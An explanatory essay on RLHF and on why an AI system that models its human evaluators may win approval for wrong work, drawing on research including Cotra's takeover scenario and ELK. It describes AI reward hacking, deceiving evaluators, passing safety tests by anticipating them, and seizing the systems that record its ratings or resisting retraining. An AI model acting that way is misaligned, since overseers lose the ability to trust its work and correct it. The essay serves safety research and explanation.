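# Why a more accurate model of a human evaluator can make approval-seeking AI more dangerous

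## How human approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that rates the action, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high numbers. In a video game, the number can be the score. Nobody can write down a scoring rule for helpful answers, but most people can recognise a helpful answer, so RLHF bases the number on their judgements. Developers have used RLHF on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and most other chat assistants.

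The evaluator is the person whose judgement becomes the reward, and the policy is the system being trained. Evaluators sometimes approve of work that is wrong, and researchers disagree about what happens as AI systems get better at predicting evaluators. Some expect the systems to become better at producing work that looks right but isn't. Others expect the same knowledge to help the systems understand what people want. The outcome may also depend on which part of the training process does the predicting.

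### From comparisons to a score

Modern RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. The method has three steps.

People express approval by comparing outputs. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. They could also call a tie or decline to compare. The experiments used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. With a language model, the evaluator compares two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril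 Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer.

A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It is a neural network that gives every output a score r, and the scores of two outputs, A and B, imply a probability that the evaluator will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the resulting scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points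 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

Finally, the policy trains against the reward model and shifts towards outputs that score well. Liu and colleagues describe a standard safeguard for language models, which is to maximise the average score minus a penalty that grows as the policy's outputs drift from the starting model's. Without the penalty, the policy may find outputs that score higher by exploiting weaknesses in the reward model but are no better.

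Developers use a reward model because human time is limited. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made these in less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. So nearly all the reward it received was a prediction of what a person would have preferred.

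The method now has variants. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses an AI as the evaluator, and for tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers often replace judgement with an automatic check. Human preferences are still used, however. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning.

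### Correctness, judgement and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. Correctness (R*) is what the developers want, for instance that a program works. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The evaluator's judgement (R-human) comes from one person, usually in a hurry, who takes shortcuts, misses subtle errors and approves flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model's score (R-train) is a cheap, automated substitute for that judgement, and it is the only one of the three that the policy receives in training.

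R-human differs from R* when the evaluator accepts something wrong or rejects something right. This is the gap between approval and correctness. R-train differs from R-human when the reward model mispredicts the evaluator, which is the gap between judgement and score. The early experiments produced a clear case of each gap.

In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI, the hand instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators, who saw a flat picture with few clues to depth, approved. The reward model had correctly learned that people liked clips of this sort, so more comparisons by the same people through the same camera would have reinforced the error. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to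 judge.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in their reward model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This covers slips of attention, which cancel out over many comparisons, but not a camera angle that fools everybody in the same direction. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which mentions the robot hand as an early example, proves a general version of this point. It assumes that the evaluator sees only part of what happens, that the same events always produce the same view, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Unlimited comparisons remove the reward model's errors but not the evaluator's, so standard RLHF favours whichever policy looks best to the evaluator, given what the evaluator believes about the unseen part.

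In the other case, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using only comparisons collected at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The "evaluator" was a program that always chose the clip with the higher game score, so the fault lay in the reward model rather than in the evaluator's judgement. DeepMind (2017), which developed the method with OpenAI, explains that the agent keeps exploring after feedback stops, so the reward model has to extrapolate to situations it has no comparisons for. If it overestimates the reward for some behaviour, the agent can learn that behaviour. Collecting new comparisons during training addresses this by making the reward model more accurate in the situations the agent now reaches.

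Wen and colleagues, who later tested this with human evaluators, argue that exploiting the evaluator's judgement is more harmful than exploiting only the score. A person who looks at the output can see that it is bad and reject it if the policy has exploited only the score, but will approve it if the policy has exploited their judgement. Exploiting judgement should also be harder, because the policy trains on the score without access to the judgement, so a trick that works on the reward model must also work on people.

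Both cases are instances of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, formalizes a version of this idea. It calls a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The paper shows that simplifying the true reward, by leaving out some terms or ignoring fine distinctions, usually fails to produce an unhackable stand-in.

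Where an answer key exists, researchers can measure how much the reward differs from what correct grading would give. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a language model answers short factual questions or replies "I don't know". It gets a reward of 1 if a grader accepts the answer, 0 if the grader rejects it and 0.5 for "I don't know". Some of the graders are AI judges, which see the question and the answer but no reference answer. After training, the experimenters recompute the reward using the correct answers. The judge's verdict is used directly as the reward, with no reward model in between, so any shortfall in the recomputed reward comes from the judge. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right about a question, and the judge would accept its answer 60% of the time. Answering would get an average reward of 0.6 from the judge, but only 0.3 from a grader with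 the answer key. Since 0.6 is more than the 0.5 for "I don't know", training with the judge pushes the model to guess.

### Where a model of the evaluator can sit

A "human model" is any learned representation that predicts how people judge, what they believe or how they respond. RLHF can have a human model in three places, and a claim that a system "models its evaluator well" is hard to assess without knowing which one it refers to.

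The modelling of evaluators is most visible in the reward model, which exists to predict their choices. A more accurate reward model produces scores that match evaluators' judgements more closely, including their mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that RLHF can amplify evaluators' biases along with the reward model's own errors. The results it lists include a preference for long answers, as well as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice).

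The policy's general knowledge of people can also serve as a human model. Before RLHF begins, a language model has been trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which takes some grasp of what people believe, what persuades them and which mistakes they overlook. This knowledge changes which outputs the policy can produce to get reward, though not the reward itself. Those outputs include clear explanations of true claims and convincing defences of false ones.

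The third place is what the policy knows about a particular user, whether from a stored profile, the conversation so far or a direct statement. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses unusually blunt test messages. In one, the user claims to be John, a grader on the model's training run, and adds, "I give low scores to hedging and partial answers". Another version changes the name to Maria. In a third, John is off duty and the conversation isn't being scored. Comparing the replies can show whether the model responds to John in particular, to graders in general, or to the prospect of a score.

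### Two meanings of "approval-seeking"

In the broad sense, "approval-seeking AI" means any system whose training rewards approval, while the narrow sense covers only systems that model their evaluator and choose actions for the approval they will bring. A system can fit the broad sense without fitting the narrow one. The researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained with reward need not come to value it. In his account, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever habits led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish, for example, may learn routines for collecting rubbish without coming to value the reward.

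The robot hand is an example of approval-seeking in the broad sense. Its small control network almost certainly had no representation of a person watching through a camera. Training made some gripper positions more frequent because they earned high scores.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris explain that behaviour during training often can't show which sense applies, because training selects for behaviour and different motives can produce the behaviour that scores best. One system might pursue reward for its own sake, another might pursue it as a means to a long-term goal, and a third might have a collection of habits that together happen to earn high reward. Mallen and Shlegeris add that where the reward is flawed, the motives the developers intended are at a disadvantage, because a system that acts on them misses some reward.

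Telling the motives apart requires changing what the system believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran this test on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during a training run aimed at capabilities and without safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot further on invented documents, because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test. In one set of documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. Copies of an early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and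 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%.

That is fairly strong evidence that approval can become something like a goal, and that more training can push a model that way. The evidence comes from an automated grader and mostly coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. Their measure also doesn't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner considers the pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this pursuit spontaneously.

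Much of the worry about approval-seeking requires only the broad sense of the term, in which training selects for approval. If evaluators accept some wrong answers, and the reward model has learned to accept them too, training will make those answers more common whatever the policy's goal is. The same is true of habits such as flattery and unearned confidence. Other claims assume that approval is the system's goal. These include the claim that a system will behave well under observation and differently once no grader is present or the grader has lost power over it, and the claim that it will pass safety tests because it has worked out what the testers reward. The distinction also affects how soon a better model of evaluators changes the system's behavior. If training merely selects for approval, new knowledge about evaluators has an effect only after further training has rewarded its use.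 A system with approval as its goal could act on that knowledge in the same conversation.

A more accurate reward model would have helped the Pong agent but not the robot hand. A policy with an accurate model of its evaluators might have found the deceptive camera angle sooner, or it might have inferred that they wanted the object picked up. Better prediction of the evaluator could therefore either widen or narrow the gap between approval and correctness.

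## The argument that knowing the evaluator makes approval worth less

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, then researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that people's approval of a system's work is weaker evidence of quality if the system has a model of what people approve of. Similarly, an auditor who checks a tenth of a company's invoices learns less about the rest if the accountants knew in advance which tenth would be checked.

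### Independent audits

In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, developers have built a very capable AI system and want it to design mass transit for a new city. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that the system is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from an invented city, and then on data from stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The developers then have to decide whether to run the system on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

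Kumar and Garrabrant would trust a transit design more if the system that produced it had no model of human judgement. Such a system would know mostly about transit, so if its design looks good, the most likely explanation is that it is good. A system that also models its reviewers could win approval for a bad design, for instance by neglecting rush-hour crowding and supplying charts that reviewers find reassuring. When approval and quality differ, the reviewers can't correct the system, because they have no measure of quality other than their own judgement.

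One reply is that people don't want to be fooled, and an accurate model of them would include that preference. Kumar and Garrabrant agree that people have this preference, but point out that much then depends on the system learning it correctly and acting on it. Otherwise, reviewers should expect to be fooled to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. The difference in difficulty varies a lot between tasks. If the evaluator has a calculator, the easiest way to get an answer to a multiplication problem approved is to get it right. If a transit network's faults take ten years to appear, a persuasive bad plan may be much easier to produce than a good one.

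Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying for an exam. A student's mark reflects what they know if they learned the material, but if they studied past papers instead, it reflects how well they pass exams, and the higher the mark, the less it shows about their knowledge of the subject. The past papers stand for the human model, and the material stands for what people actually want.

Leaving out the human model doesn't fully remove the problem. If developers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they may eventually keep a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that consults a model of its reviewers as it works. Suppose one bad design in a thousand would fool the reviewers. Developers who go through ten bad versions have about a 1% chance of meeting one. A system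 that checks a million bad designs against an accurate model of the reviewers will find about a thousand.

RLHF builds the pressure into training, because the policy trains against a human model (the reward model) and also has its own knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on building AI without human models, but they conceded that even a transit network is hard to specify without modelling the people who will use it. They didn't present their arguments as decisive.

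### A worked example

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 54, and 20% of the wrong ones (the false positive rate), which is 8. Of the 62 accepted answers, 87% are right, compared with 60% of all the answers, so approval is useful evidence that an answer is right.

Now let the system learn what this evaluator looks for. The effect depends on how it uses the knowledge.

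| What the system does | Right answers | Accepted answers | Accepted answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't use the knowledge | 60 | 62 | 54 (87%) |
| Makes every wrong answer pass | 60 | 94 | 54 (57%) |
| Also swaps the 6 rejected right answers for wrong ones that pass | 54 | 100 | 54 (54%) |
| Presents only the right answers better | 60 | 68 | 60 (88%) |

If the system gets every wrong answer approved, its approval rate rises from 62% to 94%, although it answers no more questions correctly. Approval is now slight evidence that an answer is wrong, because the only answers the evaluator still rejects are six right ones. If the system then replaces those six with wrong answers that the evaluator approves, it has a perfect approval rate but gets fewer questions right than it did at the start. Approval then carries no information about whether an answer is right, because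 the evaluator accepts everything.

The benign use is to explain right answers in a way that this evaluator can follow. The evaluator then also accepts the six right answers that were rejected before, which makes approval slightly more reliable. But if the better presentation also gets one more wrong answer accepted, the share of accepted answers that are right becomes 60 of 69, just below the original 87%. The gain is small because this evaluator already accepted nearly all the right answers. If the evaluator had accepted only half of them, better presentation would raise the share from 79% to 88%.

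The evaluator usually can't tell which of these the system is doing, since approval rises in every case. If the evaluator thinks the system is equally likely to be making every wrong answer pass or only presenting right answers better, they should put the chance that an accepted answer is right at about 70%. So as long as the evaluator can't rule out the dishonest use, approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right, even when the system is honest.

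In this example, knowing the evaluator never helps the system get more questions right. If it did, for instance by revealing what an ambiguous question meant, the number of right answers would rise above 60 and approval could become worth more.

### Errors that a good predictor has to learn

How easily a system can exploit an evaluator depends partly on the kind of mistakes the evaluator makes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable" in point 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a list of reasons to expect very powerful AI to kill everyone. He concludes that the best explanation of the raters' ratings also predicts their errors.

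Suppose an evaluator compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the worse answer in 10 of them. If the mistakes are random, a predictor's best strategy is to choose the better answer every time. It will match the evaluator 90 times and judge the answers better than the evaluator does. But suppose the mistakes follow a pattern, and the evaluator picks the worse answer whenever only that answer cites a source. A predictor that learns this pattern will match the evaluator all 100 times, and it gains the extra 10 matches entirely by repeating the evaluator's mistakes.

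Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment, not about any particular AI. More ratings from the same people wouldn't help, as Lang and colleagues proved for evaluators with a partial view.

In point 20, Yudkowsky also makes a much stronger claim, that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised what human operators reward would kill them. He explains elsewhere in the list that a system can also get high ratings by deceiving the operators, corrupting them or replacing them with something else that produces the ratings. He compares this to the problem of specifying a picture that a webcam would show only if the people outside the frame were safe, which nobody knows how to do.

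The stronger claim describes only what would happen if a system aimed at ratings. In point 16 of the list, Yudkowsky doubts that training on a reward produces a system that aims at exactly that reward. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, but humans don't explicitly pursue it. Yudkowsky doesn't find this reassuring, since the system might end up with some other unwanted goal, but he doesn't predict in the list that RLHF will produce systems that seek approval above all.

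### Whether a slightly wrong reward can be catastrophic

Predictable errors in ratings don't obviously lead to disaster. Eli Tyre raised this problem in a written dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre reasoned that a reward model trained on biased ratings would be wrong in some places and that people would lose something there, but he asked why a reward that is "a little off, in a predictable direction" would be catastrophic.

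Wentworth replied that in many situations human ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want, not just "a little off." An approximate reward is fine if it is roughly right everywhere. It is dangerous if it is badly wrong in some situations, because a system that searches hard for high ratings will end up in those situations.

A short calculation supports Wentworth on this. Suppose each option has a true value and a rating that is off by at most 2 points. The top-rated option can then be at most 4 points worse than the best one, however many options the system searches, because its rating may be 2 points too high and the best option's rating 2 points too low. High average accuracy gives no such protection. Suppose the ratings are exactly right for 999,999 options with values between 0 and 100, but one worthless option has a rating of 101. The average error is only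 about a ten-thousandth of a point, but a system that searches every option and picks the top-rated one gets the worthless option.

Tyre offered a counterexample from personal experience. At 20, Tyre tried to maximise the number of pages read per day and drifted towards light, quick books. The measure seemed to have been imperfect all along, with no strange new situation involved. The example still fits Wentworth's description fairly well, because page counts are an especially poor guide to the value of light books, and maximising page counts led Tyre to those books. It also shows that the region where a measure fails can be quite ordinary. Tyre came to accept that the dangerous errors are the large ones in particular regions, and added that a powerful AI would create situations that nobody could have collected ratings for.

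Wentworth cited research on happiness as evidence that ratings differ greatly from what people want. People's happiness during an activity doesn't closely match the happiness they expected or the happiness they remember. Wentworth's example is a theme park where visitors spend 95% of the day in queues, but the queues make up perhaps 30% of their memory of it. These are good reasons to distrust ratings, but spending a day in queues is far from catastrophic, and Wentworth offered such cases only to build intuition.

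Two readers disagreed in the comments about whether optimising hard for a flawed rating has to end badly. One treated the rating as true value plus an error and cited theorems, proved with Drake Thomas, about what happens as selection gets stronger. If extreme true value is easier to find than extreme error, selecting hard for high ratings can still produce a lot of true value. The other reader objected that the true value and the error aren't independent, and that in unfamiliar situations the rating may have almost nothing to do with the value. A model of the evaluator matters here because it can make large errors in the system's favour easier to find.

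The dialogue then turned to why a system would aim at ratings. Wentworth expects a capable AI to form a fairly human concept of happiness, and thinks things might turn out all right if the AI aimed at that. But it will also form a concept of the process that produces its ratings, and whenever happiness and the ratings differ during training, aiming at the ratings earns more reward. One of his examples of where this could lead is an AI that locks its raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button for them.

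Tyre objected that training would penalise that sort of behaviour. Wentworth replied with a scenario in which the developers test the AI on simulated people. An AI that understands its training would leave the simulated people alone, because the real raters would see what it did and mark it down. Once it could reach the real raters, the same reasoning would favour the suits, since nobody would be left to give a bad mark. The AI would only need an accurate model of where its ratings come from, even if it hadn't planned any deception in advance.

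Tyre was least convinced by this part of Wentworth's account, in which a better model of the evaluator does the most harm. An AI might learn early in training that hurting people is bad, before it understands its raters in any detail, and the lesson might last. Wentworth thought such habits would matter less in a general intelligence, which would work mainly by planning towards goals. Tyre answered that GPT-4 was already pretty general and seemed closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Tyre ended up thinking the argument was a good guess about superintelligent systems, but expected the reality to be strange in ways nobody had predicted.

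Wentworth also noted a limit of point 20. It could be true even if people trained an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy humans, asked it for more of the happy ones, and got what they asked for. Point 20 concerns what happens if an AI optimises hard for the labels. It doesn't address whether training produces such an AI.

### Learning to play to the trainers' biases

Ajeya Cotra describes how training a hypothetical AI system leads to disaster in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). A company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, rewarding it on a wide range of tasks, largely according to human judgement.

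Alex learns a lot about its evaluators because every rating carries some information about what people notice, believe and care about. Magma also wants Alex to be a good assistant and to do machine learning research, so it has no reason to hide how the training works. Cotra compares Alex to a student of English who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades, and thinks Alex would probably understand its situation better than the student does.

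In Cotra's account, this knowledge leads Alex to "play the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible, and knowingly disregards what its trainers intended whenever that earns more reward. If the evaluators are wrong about something, Alex earns more by agreeing with them than by correcting them. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when Alex would have earned more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. Less blatantly, Alex could improve the day-to-day efficiency of Magma's supply chain, which people notice, at the expense of its resilience to rare shortages, which they don't.

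Magma could try to fix this with better training. In the appendices to the essay, Cotra considers several remedies and concludes that most would change the game without ending it:

- Better-informed evaluators could check how Alex treats less informed ones. They would catch some deception, but Alex could work out who the best evaluators available to Magma are and play to them.
- Magma could require Alex to justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where checking is cheap, and less well in fields such as economics and policy, where persuasive arguments are often wrong.
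- A wider variety of evaluators would cancel out some biases, and Alex might manipulate people less if it were unsure who was judging. But flattery works on nearly everyone.
- Magma could set traps, in which Alex seems to have a chance to cheat and loses reward if it takes it. Alex might still recognise a real opportunity if spotting it required knowledge that no engineer at Magma had.

Cotra's argument is strongest where checking takes a lot of work, and it assumes that training reliably finds whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Some researchers had suggested to Cotra that honesty might be simpler for a system to learn, or that a system might keep what it learned early in training. Cotra doubted that either effect would last if training kept rewarding deception. According to Cotra, it would count against this view if researchers could repeatedly predict that a model would fail to use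 an ability it had, even though training rewarded its use.

In 2022 Cotra thought experiments on existing models could reveal little, because those models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. That is no longer a good reason to dismiss experiments, since the copies of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested adapted to their grader's preferences.

### From weaker evidence to catastrophe

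These arguments support a modest conclusion and one about catastrophe. The modest conclusion is that approval is weaker evidence when the work may reflect knowledge of the evaluator. It requires that the evaluator makes predictable mistakes, that something in the training process learns to predict them, and that those predictions shape the system's behavior, through either training or its own goals. As with the robot hand, the system does not have to want approval.

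Cotra says outright that this much wouldn't amount to an existential threat. If Alex only told white lies and put its effort where people would notice it, it would be doing what students, advertisers and politicians do all the time. The catastrophic conclusion, that AI takes control from humanity, needs further premises:

- Training gives the system goals that it keeps pursuing in new situations, and people's continued control gets in the way of those goals.
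- Developers go on making the system more capable until it could defeat any attempt to stop it.
- They let it act in the outside world, where it can reach the people and computers that determine its reward.
- Their safety measures neither remove the danger nor reveal it in time.

Cotra defends the premise about goals. A system that wanted high ratings could secure them permanently by seizing the computers that record them. A system with some other long-term goal would also do better without people who could retrain it. Cotra grants that Alex might sincerely want to help people, but sees little reason to expect it, because an Alex with almost any goal would behave the same way in training. Turner's view that reward mostly strengthens habits during training gives a reason to doubt the premise about goals.

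Cotra assumes that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions. These premises are partly stipulations, made to show what would happen without a special effort, "not because I believe they are true". The essay therefore supports a conditional forecast that takeover is more likely than not if nobody does much to prevent it.

A more accurate model of the evaluator contributes to only part of this. It would make a system that already had bad goals harder to catch, but it wouldn't by itself give a system long-term goals or connect it to the internet. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that a good psychological model makes it easier to hide one's activity, break into secure systems and manipulate people, because it shows what mistakes people are likely to make and what they will overlook. They add that a system with accurate models of people would need only a small design change to use those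 models to manipulate them.

The modest conclusion also makes the catastrophic one harder to rule out, because passing a safety test is a form of approval. Cotra describes a company that finds bad behaviour in early models, trains it out, and finds less and less of it as the models improve. Optimists would expect this pattern if the training was working, but Cotra would also expect it if the models had learned to anticipate the tests.

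## Why training may produce a predictor of the evaluator instead of an honest answerer

Evaluators who can't tell whether a system's work is good could ask the system. A system that can fool them often has the information they are missing. But a system trained to answer people's questions might learn to give the answers people would believe, even when it has reached a different conclusion. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem in work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. "Latent knowledge" means information that a system uses to make predictions but doesn't reveal in its outputs.

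### The vault and the diamond

In the report's main example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's core is a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge many of these predicted videos, a reward model learns from their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video scores well.

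Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the video. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake. If both videos end with what looks like the diamond on its pedestal, both plans get the same rating. The evaluators of the robot hand had a similar problem, but in the vault the system itself has the information that would expose the swap. If the predictor can work out what the camera will show after the swap, it must represent the swap somewhere.

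More cameras would help, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI finds ways around them. They consider adding a "reporter" to the predictor. The reporter shares the part of the network that infers what is happening, and it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on scenes they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when the scenes become too complicated for people to understand.

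Christiano, Cotra and Xu suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country".

One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's position in the predictor's variables and converts it into terms the human understands. If the diamond is in the robber's bag, the translator reports that even when the video looks normal.

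The other is the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and answers with that. It reports a theft only if a person would have noticed one. If training produces this reporter, asking it questions adds no protection, and the AI's search will still favour plans that fool people.

### How the two reporters score

Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions correctly. An honest answerer and a predictor of the people's answers would both match every answer, so they would get the same score, and the score would not favor either one in training.

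Now suppose people get 20 of the 1,000 questions wrong because a certain camera angle misleads them. The simulator predicts these mistakes and still matches every answer. The translator matches only 980, and training penalises it for answering the other 20 correctly. The simulator has this advantage only when people's mistakes follow a pattern.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of both results for "robustly capable" agents, which behave optimally however their environment changes. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong somewhere else, a training method that doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer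 might correctly label thousands of pieces of code as working or broken. The labels fit "this code works" and "the engineer would say this code works" equally well, but only the second is true of code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find.

No real system is optimal in every environment. The result about perfect feedback shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is, and it applies only to training that depends on behaviour alone. A method that examined how the system reaches its answers might do better.

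Christiano, Cotra and Xu first tried to use better data to distinguish an honest reporter from one that simulates the observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that would fool an observer, and supply the correct answer. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong, so the trainers can tell it apart from an honest one.

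But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 flaws, answers correctly. This reporter would fail only later, if the AI exploited something no person understands, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors. No operator could have put that into the training data. AI assistants could teach the operators more, but teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more resources than training the predictor did.

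Christiano, Cotra and Xu treat this as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for a case where it would fail. Any coherent case counts, however unlikely, so their counterexamples show that a method is not guaranteed to work but do not show how often it would work in practice.

### What a ready-made model of people changes

When both reporters fit the training answers, the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) compares how long a description each reporter needs, assuming that training favours simpler solutions.

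A system that answers questions about the near future, such as whether somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, needs a detailed model of the world, including how people behave and what they say. With this model, the system can already predict what an evaluator would answer, so it only has to find that prediction and output it. To answer honestly, it needs rules that connect its own concepts to human language, and there may be many of them.

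Christiano illustrates this with invented figures. The world model takes a trillion bits to describe, and both versions need it. Using the model to predict human answers takes another 1,000 bits, while translating it honestly takes another 10,000. The difference of 9,000 bits is negligible next to a trillion, but under a standard mathematical version of the preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves a solution's initial probability, so honest translation starts out 2^9,000 times less likely.

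The result depends less on the exact figures than on how much the system already knows about people. A system that knew nothing about them would need a description of how they think before it could simulate them, and honest translation might then be shorter to specify. The more a system already knows about people, the less it has to add to become a simulator. It need not want to deceive anyone. It may have learned that it is supposed to answer the question "what would a person say?"

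In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that a large share of the optimists he had talked to expected sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly. This view is reasonable, since a model that understands a situation might naturally describe what it understands. The description-length argument is still a reason to worry about simulators, but nobody has measured how many bits a simulator or an honest answerer takes in a large network, so we can't use the argument to estimate how often training would produce simulators.

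### Making the evaluator expensive to simulate

The simulator's advantage also depends on how complicated the evaluator is. One person watching one video is fairly easy to predict, but a panel that combines many people's answers with extra footage and advice from AI systems is harder, especially if those systems are as large as the one in training. A system can't easily contain a full simulation of several others its own size, so answering honestly might become easier than simulating the panel.

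Christiano used this idea in his proposed remedy, but by his figures it isn't enough alone. He supposed that predicting the elaborate process would take 2,000 bits, which is twice as many bits as predicting an ordinary person but still far fewer than the 10,000 for honest translation.

He therefore added a way for the translation rules to offset their own length. The system would learn to produce both an honest answer and a prediction of the ordinary human answer. Training would then fill in its detailed knowledge of people, keeping only versions in which the two outputs agree on questions that people get right. Because the translation rules would help determine how people use language, they would save about 10,000 bits in the description of people. Honest translation and prediction together take 11,000 bits, so the net addition would be 1,000. Simulating the elaborate process would still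 add 2,000, so honesty would be the simpler option.

Christiano called the assumptions behind this calculation "somewhat-heroic". *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up written after joint work with him, identifies many problems with the proposal and patches for some of them. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano also doubted that developers could keep making evaluation harder to simulate. A system might use itself as a rough model of the AI assistants instead of simulating each one. And if even very smart assistants can do little more than install smaller cameras, adding smarter ones won't make evaluation much more complex.

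Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined several related remedies, which penalise a reporter for something that a simulator should need more of.

A penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator if the reporter has to build its own model of how people reason, because the translator needs only definitions of the concepts in the question. But this advantage could disappear as the predictor's model of the world grows, since a person's model has a fixed size. If the predictor represents a room as atoms and fields, the rules for finding the people in it could become longer than a description of how a person would count them.

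Penalizing computing time looks more promising. To answer even a simple question, a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning, whereas a translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. However, if the training questions need only easy reasoning, the simulator's computing time stays fixed while the translator's increases as the predictor grows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, because a carefully chosen set of hard questions might still let the translator use less computation than the simulator.

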